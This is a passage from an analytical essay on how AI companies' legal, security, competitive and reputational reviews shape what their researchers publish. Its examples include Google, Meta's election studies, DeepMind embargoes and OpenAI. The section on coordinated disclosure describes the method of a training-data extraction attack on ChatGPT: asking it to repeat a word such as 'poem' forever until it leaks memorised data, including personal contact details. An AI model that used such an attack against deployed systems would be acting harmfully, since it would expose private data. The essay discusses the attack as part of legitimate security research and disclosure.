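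Google had this problem when it listed in 2004. *Playboy* published an interview with the company's founders shortly before the share sale, and Google responded by adding the interview to its prospectus, the document that describes the offering to investors. For a research paper, the smallest fix would normally be to remove a prediction about sales or market demand. If a lawyer believes the paper as a whole would promote the shares, the company can hold it until the restricted period ends.

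If researchers find a product flaw serious enough to matter to investors, the company may have to describe it in the prospectus. Deleting the finding from the paper would not remove that duty and could make matters worse, because investors can sue over a prospectus that omits an important fact.

### Legal terms used wrongly

Researchers sometimes use a word in its everyday sense without knowing that it has a narrower legal one. In European privacy law, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to, for example, the loss or unauthorised disclosure of data. If a model repeats a phone number from a public web page, it is at least debatable whether that is a breach. Lawyers use "sensitive data" for categories such as health and religion, which do not include an ordinary phone number. "Infringement" implies that copying was unlawful, which a court may have to decide.

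Authors can fix a misused term by replacing or defining it, so it is no reason to delay a paper. They could write "disclosure" instead of "breach", or explain that "sensitive" means anything a person would not want strangers to read. Reuters reported that Google responded to the misused terms with "a thorough edit", but correcting a handful of terms does not normally require one. A lawyer can mark each term and explain its legal meaning, and the authors can then choose wording that is correct and as strong as their evidence.

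### True findings that could hurt the company in court

Suppose researchers discover that their company's model can reproduce long passages from copyrighted novels. They obtained the passages lawfully, the experiment is sound, and the paper discloses no secret. Printing a whole chapter in the paper might infringe copyright, but they can avoid that by quoting a short extract and reporting how much the model reproduced. No legal rule then prevents publication, but a novelist's lawyers could still use the paper as evidence against the company.

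The company has real reasons to want the finding removed. American courts generally admit an employee's statement about matters within the job as evidence against the employer, so the company could not easily exclude the paper as hearsay. The paper might also help show that the company knew its model copied books and carried on regardless. If a court found the infringement wilful, the maximum statutory damages would rise from $30,000 to $150,000 per work.

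Courts have already considered research on memorisation. In August 2024 a federal judge in California allowed artists to pursue copyright claims over an image generator, and noted that the artists had cited academic work showing that such systems can reproduce training images. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics and referred to research showing that language models can contain their training data.

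A company lawyer could add that the researchers have not shown infringement. Whether copying is unlawful depends on questions an experiment cannot settle, such as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The lawyer could also argue that managers may stop research on their company's own model if it creates evidence for people suing the company, since competitors that do no such research avoid that risk. On this view, it is better to let lawyers remove a few damaging results than to lose the research programme.

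Researchers' lack of legal expertise justifies removing a legal conclusion from their paper. "The model infringes copyright" can become "the model reproduced 240 words of the novel without a mistake", which is what the researchers know. But it does not justify removing the result. The risk of a lawsuit is not an error in the paper, because the result is equally accurate whether or not anyone sues. Writers whose books the model copies have an interest in knowing this, as do customers who might publish the output without realising where it came from.

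Deleting the result may not protect the company very well either. The model still reproduces the text, and outsiders can run similar experiments. In a lawsuit, the other side can usually demand relevant drafts, data and emails unless attorney-client privilege protects them, and a company that expects to be sued has a duty to preserve such material. If jurors learn that the company cut the result from a draft, the cut could look worse to them than the result itself.

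The argument about incentives is harder to answer. Some companies probably would study memorisation less if they could not control the results' release. However, much of the public benefit of such research depends on others learning the findings, and little of that benefit remains if lawyers remove any finding that matters to a court. The company can still use the finding internally to fix its model, for example by removing repeated passages from the training data. It is also in a better position if it corrects a problem it knows about than if it does nothing.

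On balance, a legal reviewer should be able to correct a paper's claims about the law, but not remove a true result because a court might consider it. The exception is a result that a court order or a confidentiality term in a settlement prohibits the company from publishing. Otherwise, the most the company can fairly ask for is some warning before publication, so that its trial lawyers can prepare.

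### Rule, sentence and smallest cure

To show that an objection is legal and not just a preference, a reviewer should be able to name the rule the draft would break, the sentence that would break it, and the smallest change that would fix the problem. For example, a lawyer who objects to a phone number in a paper on data extraction can cite a particular country's privacy law, point to the sentence containing the number, and suggest masking it. A reviewer who asks for a more positive tone cannot name a rule, and neither can one who objects to a true finding only because a claimant might quote it.

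A company writes its own confidentiality policy, so a reviewer could meet this test by citing the policy against almost anything. A reviewer who cites it should also identify the trade secret that the sentence would reveal or the promise to a third party that it would break. Sometimes the reviewer knows the rule but cannot explain the circumstances, for example because the company is secretly negotiating a merger. The reviewer can still tell the author which sentence is the problem and how long it has to stay out.

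Small changes made for legal reasons can also add up. A paper may still support its result without its training proportions, or without the model's name, but not without both of these and the examples. The authors can usually judge better than the lawyer which details the result depends on, so they should propose the change once they know which sentence breaks which rule. The lawyer then only has to decide whether the revised version still breaks it.

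## Keeping the legal check apart from editing the findings

If a lawyer's job is only to decide whether a text breaks a rule, someone else must be responsible for how the text presents the findings. A company can build this division into its review procedure by giving each reviewer different powers over the manuscript. No AI company appears to use the whole procedure described here, but Google announced something like the first stage in 2021, and Meta accepted several of the other safeguards when it worked with academics on studies of the 2020 American election.

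### How the procedure works

The author starts by filling in a short questionnaire about facts that could create a legal problem. The questions might cover personal data, unpublished product details, another company's material, and claims that someone broke the law. If every answer is no, the paper skips legal review. The questionnaire should not include a question about criticism of the company, because a yes would bring in extra reviewers for non-legal reasons. Google's "sensitive topics" list had this weakness, since it selected papers by subject. Authors will sometimes answer wrongly, so a lawyer could read a small random sample of the papers that skipped review.

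A lawyer who receives a paper can comment on it but not edit it. Each comment has to cite a legal rule and a passage, so the author could ignore a comment such as "Please soften the introduction".

The author then chooses the new wording, and the lawyer checks only whether it solves the legal problem. If they cannot agree, they need some way to appeal.

Next, a scientist who does not work on the product compares the original draft with the revised one. Suppose the draft reported that a safety filter missed a third of harmful requests, and the author, tired of arguing, changed this to "the filter could be improved". Both statements are true and neither breaks a law, but the second leaves out the failure rate, so the scientist would ask the author to put it back. The scientist still works for the company and may have the same senior managers as the product team. A university scientist who had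 signed a confidentiality agreement would be more independent, but arranging this would take longer.

Press staff read the paper last. They can suggest clearer wording and prepare answers for journalists, but the author may decline any suggestion without giving a reason. If the company disagrees with the paper's interpretation, press staff can publish a separate statement under the company's name.

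### Sorting the edits that Carlini reported

The edits that Nicholas Carlini attributed to Google's lawyers in his 2021 email are a useful test of this procedure because they include several kinds of change.

| Reported edit | Most likely kind | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| "breach" deleted | Legal correction | Very little, though the authors could have kept the word and defined it |
| "sensitive" deleted | Legal correction | The word also has an ordinary meaning that the authors may have intended |
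| "concerns" changed to "considerations" | Tone | Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control tone |
| "dangers" changed to "risks" | Tone | Google made the same denial, and "risk" is also a standard term in security research |
| References to Google technology deleted | Confidentiality or reputation | The deleted references are not public |
| Finding on copyrighted content deleted | Removal of a finding | Google could argue that it was a legal conclusion |

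The same change of wording can be harmless in one place and misleading in another. "Ethical considerations" is a common heading in machine learning papers, and few readers would notice if it replaced "ethical concerns" there. But in the public version of the extraction paper, Carlini and colleagues write that "there are still ethical concerns even though the model and data are public". If they had written "considerations" instead, they would not have told readers that something might be wrong. So the scientist who compares the drafts has to read whole sentences and cannot rely on a list of words.

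Deleting "breach" probably did little damage. The paper says that extracting users' messages from a model such as Gmail's autocomplete "would break data confidentiality". It is unclear whether that sentence ever contained "breach", but the warning is just as strong without it.

The same passage helps in judging why references to Google technology were deleted. It mentions that Gmail's autocomplete learned from users' private messages. Google researchers had already described that system in a published paper, so a lawyer could not call the information confidential. If the deleted references were similar, the most likely reason for removing them was to protect Google's reputation. If they revealed how an unreleased product worked, the lawyers were right to object.

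Carlini (2025) later gave Google's lawyers some support on copyright. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, he warns lawyers not to read too much into his experiments. He was looking for phone numbers and addresses, not novels or paintings, and he stopped at about 600 memorised passages because checking them by hand was slow. He thinks the only finding in the papers that matters for copyright is that models sometimes output their training data. Under the procedure, the researchers would have kept that finding and dropped only any legal conclusion they had drawn from it.

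### The Meta election studies

Meta's election studies are the fullest public example of a company giving up control over the text of research about its own products. Meta, then named Facebook, announced that 17 outside academics would work with its researchers to study how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes (Facebook, 2020). Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose the other 15. The company funded the research but did not pay the academics. It said it had no veto over publication but was entitled to "review (not approve or reject)" the papers and to remove confidential or personally identifiable information.

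Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues explain how this worked in practice in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. Each paper had a few academic "core authors" who had the final say when the team disagreed about the analysis plan or the text. Meta carried out its legal and privacy reviews when the researchers proposed their plans, before anyone had analysed the data, so its lawyers could not object to a result for being embarrassing. After that, Meta could request changes only to protect confidential or personal information, and it requested none for this paper.

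The project also appointed Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, as an independent observer. He described further barriers between the research and the rest of the company in an interview with Hendrix, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023). Meta employees outside the research team were not allowed to see the results until shortly before publication. The academics hired their own press team and refused to meet Meta's. Meta wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, before the papers came out, but waited after Stroud and Tucker objected.

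Some of the published results suited Meta better than others. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) studied about 35,000 users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for money. The researchers paid 27% of them to stay off one platform for the six weeks before the election, and the rest to stay off it for one week. The longer break had almost no effect on political polarization. Leaving Facebook may have reduced support for Donald Trump, but this effect did not reach the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The paper reports this result even though Facebook's possible influence on votes is a delicate subject for Meta.

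When the first four papers appeared in July 2023, Clegg said they added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not alone cause harmful polarization. Wagner and the journal *Science* objected to his interpretation. Wagner told Hendrix that some of Clegg's claims went beyond the papers, and that nobody serious had argued that social media was the only cause. Keeping press staff away from a manuscript therefore doesn't prevent the company from describing the results misleadingly after publication.

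#### "Independence by permission"

In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner, who had observed about 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews, disagreed in his *Science* assessment, "Independence by permission". Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) quotes him as writing that "independence by permission is not independent at all". He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but did not recommend the project as a model for others.

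His objections mostly concern decisions that came before the writing. Some academics wanted to invent features and test whether these would reduce polarization, but Meta allowed them only to change or remove existing ones. The academics had turned down temporary employment at Meta to protect their independence, so they never had the raw data about individual users. They could check Meta's code, watch its researchers run analyses on a shared screen, and repeat some analyses on data without identifying details.

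Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments on the platforms first, and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. As a result, the first headlines were favourable to the company. Wagner also noted innocent reasons for this order, since the experiments were quicker to analyse and leading journals were more likely to accept them.

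#### The dispute over the news feed

A paper can also leave out changes that the company made to its platform during the study, as a dispute in 2024 showed. Andrew Guess of Princeton University and other members of the project had compared Facebook's usual algorithmically ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election to reduce false claims about voter fraud. Guess's team had not reported these changes. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so for part of that time the ranked feed contained unusually little content from untrustworthy sources.

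Bagchi and colleagues used another dataset from Meta to estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% while the emergency measures were probably in force. If the measures had lowered the share by that much throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would normally have contained only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. This calculation is rough because the measures began nearly six weeks into the experiment, which makes the correction smaller, but a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of their effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

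The original researchers stood by their conclusions, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook used at the time. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Wagner said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to influence the study. Even so, the academics' control over the wording did not protect them from a change in the product they were studying, and neither a lawyer nor a scientist would have noticed the omission by comparing two drafts.

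### Where the separation fails

#### "Confidential" can cover almost anything

The political advertising paper shows how a company can withhold important information without asking for edits. The researchers had planned to report how many minutes a day people spent on Facebook and Instagram. Meta regarded this as "sensitive business information" and would not release it, so the researchers reported each person's use relative to the sample average. Readers can tell from those figures that one user spent twice as long on Facebook as another, but not how long either spent.

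To their credit, Allcott and colleagues disclosed the restriction and Meta's reason for it. But their statement that Meta requested no changes after its pre-publication review could, on its own, give too favourable an impression, because the company had already limited the data. Meta's definition of sensitive information was also rather flexible. In the deactivation study, Allcott and colleagues reported that everyone in the main sample had used the platform for more than 15 minutes a day.

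A company could reduce this problem by agreeing before the research starts which numbers it will treat as confidential. That would prevent it from inventing a reason for confidentiality after seeing an unwelcome result. It would not help with unplanned discoveries, which are common in research on AI systems.

#### Wording carries legal weight

The procedure requires people to tell a legal objection from an objection to tone, which can be hard when a single phrase invites both. In one lawsuit over AI image generators, a court filing quoted Carlini as saying that diffusion models "are explicitly trained to reconstruct the training set". A diffusion model learns by recovering training images from noisy copies of them, so the phrase accurately describes the mathematical "objective" used in training. Carlini protested that he was not describing the developers' "goal", since nobody builds such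 a model to copy old pictures. A company lawyer could fairly have warned the researchers that judges might confuse the two. The researchers could then have kept the technical statement and added a sentence explaining the difference.

Numbers can have the same effect. Another filing described the same experiment as finding only 109 copies among 175 million generated images. Carlini considers this misleading because the researchers selected 350,000 training images that the model might have memorised and generated 500 pictures for each. He says the correct comparison is with 350,000. Using the larger figure makes copying look 500 times rarer, yet a company lawyer could have put it in the paper without making any number false.

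Words like "worrying" are harder to handle because a claimant might quote them as evidence that the company's own scientists knew about a danger. A request to remove such a word may therefore be more than a matter of taste. The lawyer should probably explain the legal consequence and leave the decision to the author. Some authors will then choose a milder word, knowing what they are giving up.

#### Authors soften drafts in advance

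A researcher who knows what reviewers dislike can avoid it in the first draft. The lawyer then has nothing to object to, and the scientist who compares the two versions finds no difference. Carlini's email may have encouraged this at Google, because hundreds of colleagues learned from it exactly which words had caused trouble. Such self-censorship is hard to detect. For example, Carlini may have titled his blog post "Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models" to avoid an argument, because a reviewer asked him to, or because he thought it was a good title.

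There seems to be no public evidence of how often AI researchers soften their drafts in advance. A related example from the election studies concerns data rather than wording. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer the academics' questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. For one paper, the academics wanted network data, showing who was connected to whom, and understood that Meta had refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was reticence or a misunderstanding. He did see Meta's staff freely offer advice on research methods, which the academics sometimes took.

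A company can make self-censorship somewhat easier to notice. The scientist who checks the meaning could read the tables of results before the text, then ask whether the abstract is weaker than the results justify. Authors could also write down what they plan to measure before they start, as the election researchers did, so they would have to explain any missing result. Neither step helps when a researcher avoids a risky subject altogether.

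#### The company has already chosen the data

In *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research*, Heiss and Freiling (2026) argue that platforms can influence research by deciding how to define a concept and sharing only the data that fit the definition. Registering an analysis plan in advance does not solve this, because the plan can cover only the data the company offers. They compare this with food and medicine, where scientists can study a product's ingredients without the manufacturer's help.

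The argument applies less strongly to AI companies' own employees, who can often test the company's models directly. But managers still decide which unreleased models employees may use and whether they may examine users' conversations. For example, a study of how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice is much more useful if the researchers can examine real conversations, rather than only the chatbot's answers to questions they wrote themselves. Without the real conversations, they could miss the problem even if they are free to publish everything they find.

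### Cost in time and staff

For ordinary papers, the procedure need not take much staff time. Suppose a company produces 1,000 papers a year, about the number of research projects Jeff Dean counted at Google, and the questionnaire sends a fifth of them to lawyers. If each questionnaire takes half an hour, and each selected paper takes a lawyer four hours and a scientist two, the total is 1,700 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. These figures are guesses, and difficult papers will take much longer. But Google's existing review was also time-consuming, judging by the long email exchange over the extraction paper.

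The election studies took far more time. The meetings that Wagner observed took more than 500 hours, and they were only part of the work. The company had hoped for initial papers in mid-2021 at the earliest, but the first ones appeared two years later. It is unclear how much of this delay the safeguards caused, since the team was also preparing large amounts of data for 17 papers. Wagner thought the delay had made Meta less likely to change its platforms in response to the results before the 2024 election. The work also left the academics less time for other research.

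Safeguards on that scale make sense for a few studies in which the public has a strong interest and the company has a lot to lose. Most AI papers need only the questionnaire, the lawyer's comments and a second scientist's reading. The larger safeguards also require money that not all researchers have. The academics in the election studies could refuse Meta's money because they had other funds to pay for research assistants and a press team, but Wagner pointed out that researchers in many other countries could not afford to do the same.

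## Delays and refusals for security, competition or reputation

A paper that breaks no law can still wait months for approval or never get it. Reviewers may worry that attackers could use it, that competitors could learn from it, or that it would make the company look bad. Authors often get these objections in the same round of review as the lawyers' comments, and a reviewer who asks for a delay may not say which of these concerns is the reason.

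### Security and coordinated disclosure

Under the established practice of coordinated or responsible disclosure, computer security researchers report a flaw privately to whoever maintains the product, then publish after a fixed period that gives the maintainer time to repair it. According to Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018), several experts thought AI research could borrow from this model. Researchers might wait to publish a harmful result until a countermeasure was ready, or publish it without some of the details. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, agreed that such selective openness would set research back but thought it was worth accepting the setback.

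Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, used coordinated disclosure for a flaw in ChatGPT. Seven of the ten researchers listed Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, as an affiliation. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it eventually stopped and produced other text, some of it memorised from its training data, including a real person's email address and phone number. The team recovered more than ten thousand passages of training data for about $200.

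The researchers give the dates in a blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*:

| Date in 2023 | Event | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Milad Nasr notices that ChatGPT behaves strangely when a prompt repeats "poem" | 140 |
| 31 July | The team finds that long passages of the output match a public collection of training data | 120 |
| 30 August | The team sends OpenAI a draft of the paper | 90 |
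| 28 November | The team publishes | 0 |

The 90 days began when OpenAI received the draft, so the time the researchers had spent understanding the flaw and writing it up did not shorten OpenAI's time to respond. The researchers also sent early drafts to the developers of the other models they had studied.

When 404 Media published *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, its reporters could no longer reproduce the attack, because ChatGPT refused to repeat the word. But the researchers had warned that blocking one attack is much easier than fixing the underlying weakness. ChatGPT had still memorised parts of its training data, and someone might find another way to extract them. The peer-reviewed version by Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, describes two attacks, one more than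 the original paper. If OpenAI had been entitled to delay publication until it had completely solved the problem, the paper might never have appeared.

Waiting longer might not have kept the attack secret. Nasr and colleagues report that several other researchers independently discovered the same trick in early August 2023, although those researchers did not realise that the output was training data.

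OpenAI could not hold the paper beyond the 90 days because its authors worked elsewhere. An employee who finds a similar flaw in their own company's model is in a weaker position. The company both repairs the flaw and decides when the paper may appear, so it could keep extending the delay. A fairer arrangement would be to set a publication date when the employee reports the flaw, and to extend it only if a security specialist can explain what still needs repair.

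Some findings are dangerous to publish however long the delay. If a test showed that a chatbot could help someone make a particular pathogen, the developer might repair the chatbot, but the paper could still help an attacker who used another model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) that companies publish the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations of biological safety tests. Companies would share detailed descriptions of threats only within trusted networks, and would keep a model's specific vulnerabilities private. The Forum adds that even a main finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat.

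A company that follows this guidance can usually still tell the public that it did the study and what the study's limitations were. However, the private tier also includes training data, which companies like to keep secret for commercial reasons. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a company is withholding information for security or commercial reasons. Anthropic's redactions of its own safety reports present the same problem.

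### Competition

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind delays certain papers by six months, as summarised in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The embargo applies to content the company considers strategic, as Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* explains. The Financial Times based its report on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

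One current researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company releasing the 2017 Transformer paper today. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* points out that Google invented the design but was slow to profit from it. Google's managers would understandably not want to repeat the experience.

ITdaily reports that DeepMind's policy began to change when it merged with Google Brain in 2023, and that DeepMind acknowledged the change but said it still shared a lot of research. DeepMind does not appear to have published a definition of "strategic". Without one, an author cannot easily argue that a paper falls outside the embargo.

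ITdaily reports that DeepMind also blocked some papers about vulnerabilities in other companies' AI systems because it did not want to seem "hostile". DeepMind staff had been able to publish one such paper, the ChatGPT extraction paper, in 2023. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that DeepMind does not block papers on security vulnerabilities and regularly publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because any blocked papers are not public.

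Meta appears to have had commercial reasons for adding a review at its Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) in 2025. That October, Huang and Weinberg reported in The Information that Meta had been pushing the laboratory to contribute more to its products and to spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. Meta does not appear to have explained publicly what the new reviewers look for, so it is unclear whether they can stop a paper or how long they can hold it.

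Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR in 2013, was so unhappy with the changes that he talked to colleagues about resigning as its chief scientist. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reports that he told staff in November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year to start a company. The review may have contributed, but he also rejected the approach to AI that most of the industry was pursuing. The Decoder reports that he was also reacting to Meta's choice of someone else as chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory. Meta planned to become a partner in his company, which suggests they parted on fairly good terms.

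Neither Google nor Meta appears to have announced a change to these publication rules in 2026, but Google has reorganised some of its research. According to a July 2026 Financial Times report summarised in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, Google had moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other work over the previous year. AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins, and millions of researchers have used it. When the embargo became public, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, named AlphaFold as the kind of project that Google might no longer release so readily. Moving researchers to other work can reduce the number of open papers as effectively as restricting publication.

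### Reputation

In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on how AI could damage the economy. The sources said this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures from the company's economic research team, according to an extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

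OpenAI denied suppressing research. Rob Friedlander, a spokesperson, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had written in an internal reply to Cunningham's concerns that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but, as the leading company putting AI into the world, was also "expected to take agency for the outcomes".

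Friedlander's answer is about how much research the team does, but the complaint was about which results it can publish, and a growing team can still withhold unfavorable ones. Kwon's message is more revealing because he accepted that OpenAI's commercial position affects how it should handle research, though he did not say that it should withhold any findings. The accusation has less documentary support than the ones against Google in 2020, when reporters could quote from drafts and internal emails. Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* identifies a paper that OpenAI blocked or altered.

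The team's reporting line gives some reason for concern. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whom Gizmodo describes as an expert in damage control. Economists may expect an executive responsible for the company's public image to judge their work partly by its publicity value.

An earlier departure suggests that researchers can also struggle to publish simply because too many people review their work, perhaps even when each reviewer's objection is sensible. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, wrote when he left in October 2024 that the company reviewed its publications from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics important to him.

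OpenAI has continued to publish on job losses since the dispute, so the subject is evidently not forbidden. In April 2026 its economists estimated that 18% of American jobs were at relatively higher risk in the near term, according to Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*. Their report, *The AI jobs transition framework*, warns against both "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact". OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* also includes layoffs among the team's research topics. But the April estimate was less alarming than many other forecasts, so its publication does not show what OpenAI would do with a much worse result.

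OpenAI has also begun to pay outside economists to study its data. It launched the Economic Research Exchange in June (OpenAI, 2026), and its request for proposals offers each project a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for a research assistant. The researchers sign a confidentiality agreement and design and analyze their studies independently, but they must coordinate publication with OpenAI to ensure "accuracy, privacy protection, legal compliance, and appropriate context".

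"Appropriate context" is a much vaguer ground for objection than accuracy, law or privacy. An author can answer an objection about accuracy with evidence, and can ask which law or privacy promise a sentence would break, but a reviewer could claim that almost any unwelcome result needs more context. In its 2020 election studies, Meta could request changes only to protect confidential or personal information, which left less room for arguments about presentation. OpenAI's request for proposals also sets no time limit for the review, but it calls the terms preliminary, so the signed contracts may be more precise.

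### Telling the reasons apart

A reviewer with a security objection should be able to describe the harm, say who would suffer it, and give a date or event that will end the delay. Competitive and reputational objections often lack these details. An end date doesn't reliably show whether an objection is about security, though, because DeepMind's competitive embargo also lasts a fixed time, and a dangerous biological finding may have to stay private indefinitely.

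Asking whether the reviewer would object to the opposite result can help distinguish concern about reputation from concern about competition. Suppose researchers compare Gemini with a competitor's model and Gemini loses. If the company objects to the paper but would have approved it had Gemini won, it is probably protecting its reputation, because competitors could learn as much from the method either way.

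An author can test a security objection by imagining that the flaw is in another company's product. If reviewers normally give other companies 90 days to repair a flaw but want a year for their own, they should explain why the repair needs more time. They may have a good reason, such as having to retrain a model to remove a weakness, which takes longer than correcting ordinary software.

Companies often have more than one reason to object to a paper. A paper about a flaw in Gemini, for example, could help attackers and embarrass Google. The security risk would justify delaying the paper until Google fixes the flaw, or leaving out details of how to exploit it, but once that risk has passed, embarrassment would not justify a longer delay.

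### Should safety findings be exempt from competitive embargoes?

Some researchers believe that companies should never hold back safety research for competitive advantage. Carlini, who left DeepMind partly over its publication rules, wrote that safety "shouldn't be a competitive advantage", since everyone needs to be safe and nobody yet knows how. Embargoes can also make a finding less useful. Google released Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 and Gemini 2.5 in March 2025. If DeepMind had found a safety flaw in Gemini 2.0 at its release and held the paper for six months, many users would have switched models before they could read about it. Developers of other models with the same flaw would also have learned of it six months later.

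It is uncertain how often companies do this. The blog post *On closed-door AI safety research* cites several sources who say that leading AI companies keep some safety research internal, and calls doing so deliberately "safety hoarding". A company might hoard research because it expects stricter laws that would favor companies that already know how to comply, or because it wants to be known as the only safe developer. The writer acknowledges that parts of the argument are speculative. Companies also have a reason to share, since a serious accident at one of them could turn the public and regulators against them all.

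The main objection to an exemption is that some safety research also helps competitors build more capable models. In a discussion of *On closed-door AI safety research*, one commenter gave the example of scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check. These methods can also train a model to do those tasks better. Similarly, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to guide its training, partly for safety reasons. It later helped make ChatGPT a successful product.

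*Hooray for stepping out of the limelight* praises DeepMind for apparently publishing less, because openly shared research on more powerful AI contributes to a race it predicts will kill everyone. On this view, delaying a safety paper that also speeds up AI development could benefit the public, whatever the company's motive. But a company that keeps a method secret can still use it in its own products, so the embargo slows only its competitors.

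This objection applies mainly to new methods and much less to evidence of a flaw. Suppose a company finds that its model gives dangerous chemical instructions in 4% of tests, and develops a training technique that lowers this to 1%. Competitors would learn almost nothing from the 4% figure about how to build a better model, so the company should publish it once any security delay ends. The technique is a harder case. An embargo is hard to justify if the technique would mostly make other companies' models safer, because the public loses by waiting. If it would also make them much more capable, a short embargo is more reasonable, and the company could meanwhile share the technique privately with other developers' safety teams.

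Someone would have to decide which papers qualify for the exemption. Product managers could call a damaging safety test "strategic", and researchers who want to publish quickly could describe ordinary engineering as safety work. A scientist from outside the product team would be a better judge than either. The exemption would also have to cover reputational objections, or a company could still block a comparison that found its model less safe.

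## When lawyers steer research to limit liability

A company that expects lawsuits has reason to involve its lawyers in research well before anyone submits a draft. The lawyers can advise on which questions to study, how to word the results, and whether to write them down. American law lets the company keep much of this advice secret, so courts and readers may never learn why a study changed or stopped.

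### How attorney-client privilege works

Attorney-client privilege exists so that people will speak openly to their lawyers. A lawyer can talk a client out of an illegal plan only if the client has mentioned it, as Judge Yvonne Williams explained in an October 2025 ruling against Meta, the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can also cover what ordinary employees tell their company's lawyers. The privilege belongs to the company, so a researcher cannot waive it herself.

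To claim attorney-client privilege, a company has to prove that a communication was confidential and that its purpose was legal advice. A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

Suppose a lawyer asks researchers to measure how often the company's chatbot encourages self-harm, and tells them the legal department needs the answer to advise the company. The researchers send their report only to the lawyers. If a user's family later sues, the company can claim that the report is privileged. It would normally lose that claim by publishing, because privilege ends when a company reveals a confidential communication to outsiders. The lawyer's request has therefore given the company a legal reason not to publish.

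The claim may fail, because the privilege protects communications but not the facts in them. If a researcher emails a lawyer that the chatbot failed 30 of 100 tests, the family may not be able to get the email, but they can ask for the test log or question the researcher under oath. According to *In re Uber Technologies, Inc.*, California's state courts follow a similar rule, under which a factual report to a lawyer can be privileged even though the other side may get the same facts elsewhere.

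A claim of privilege also fails if the lawyer was giving business advice. *Order Following Review of In Camera Documents* records that, in a 2024 case against the online marketplace Zazzle, a federal court rejected some of the company's privilege claims because the company had blacked out factual statements or messages with only a business purpose. Labelling a message "privileged" does not settle whether it is, as the law professor David Levine says in *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (Daily Journal, 2026). The label on the objections to Timnit Gebru's paper at Google is therefore weak evidence that they contained legal advice.

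Under the crime-fraud exception, a client loses the privilege for advice used to further a crime or fraud. The privilege still covers a client's confession of a past fraud to a lawyer, but not a request for help hiding the evidence. Courts in the District of Columbia also apply the exception to other serious misconduct that undermines the legal process.

### The tobacco papers

In 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received about 4,000 pages of internal documents of the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson. He and four colleagues analysed them in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in July 1995. Peter Hanauer led an article on the lawyers' control of the company's own research, and Lisa Bero led another on research the industry funded elsewhere.

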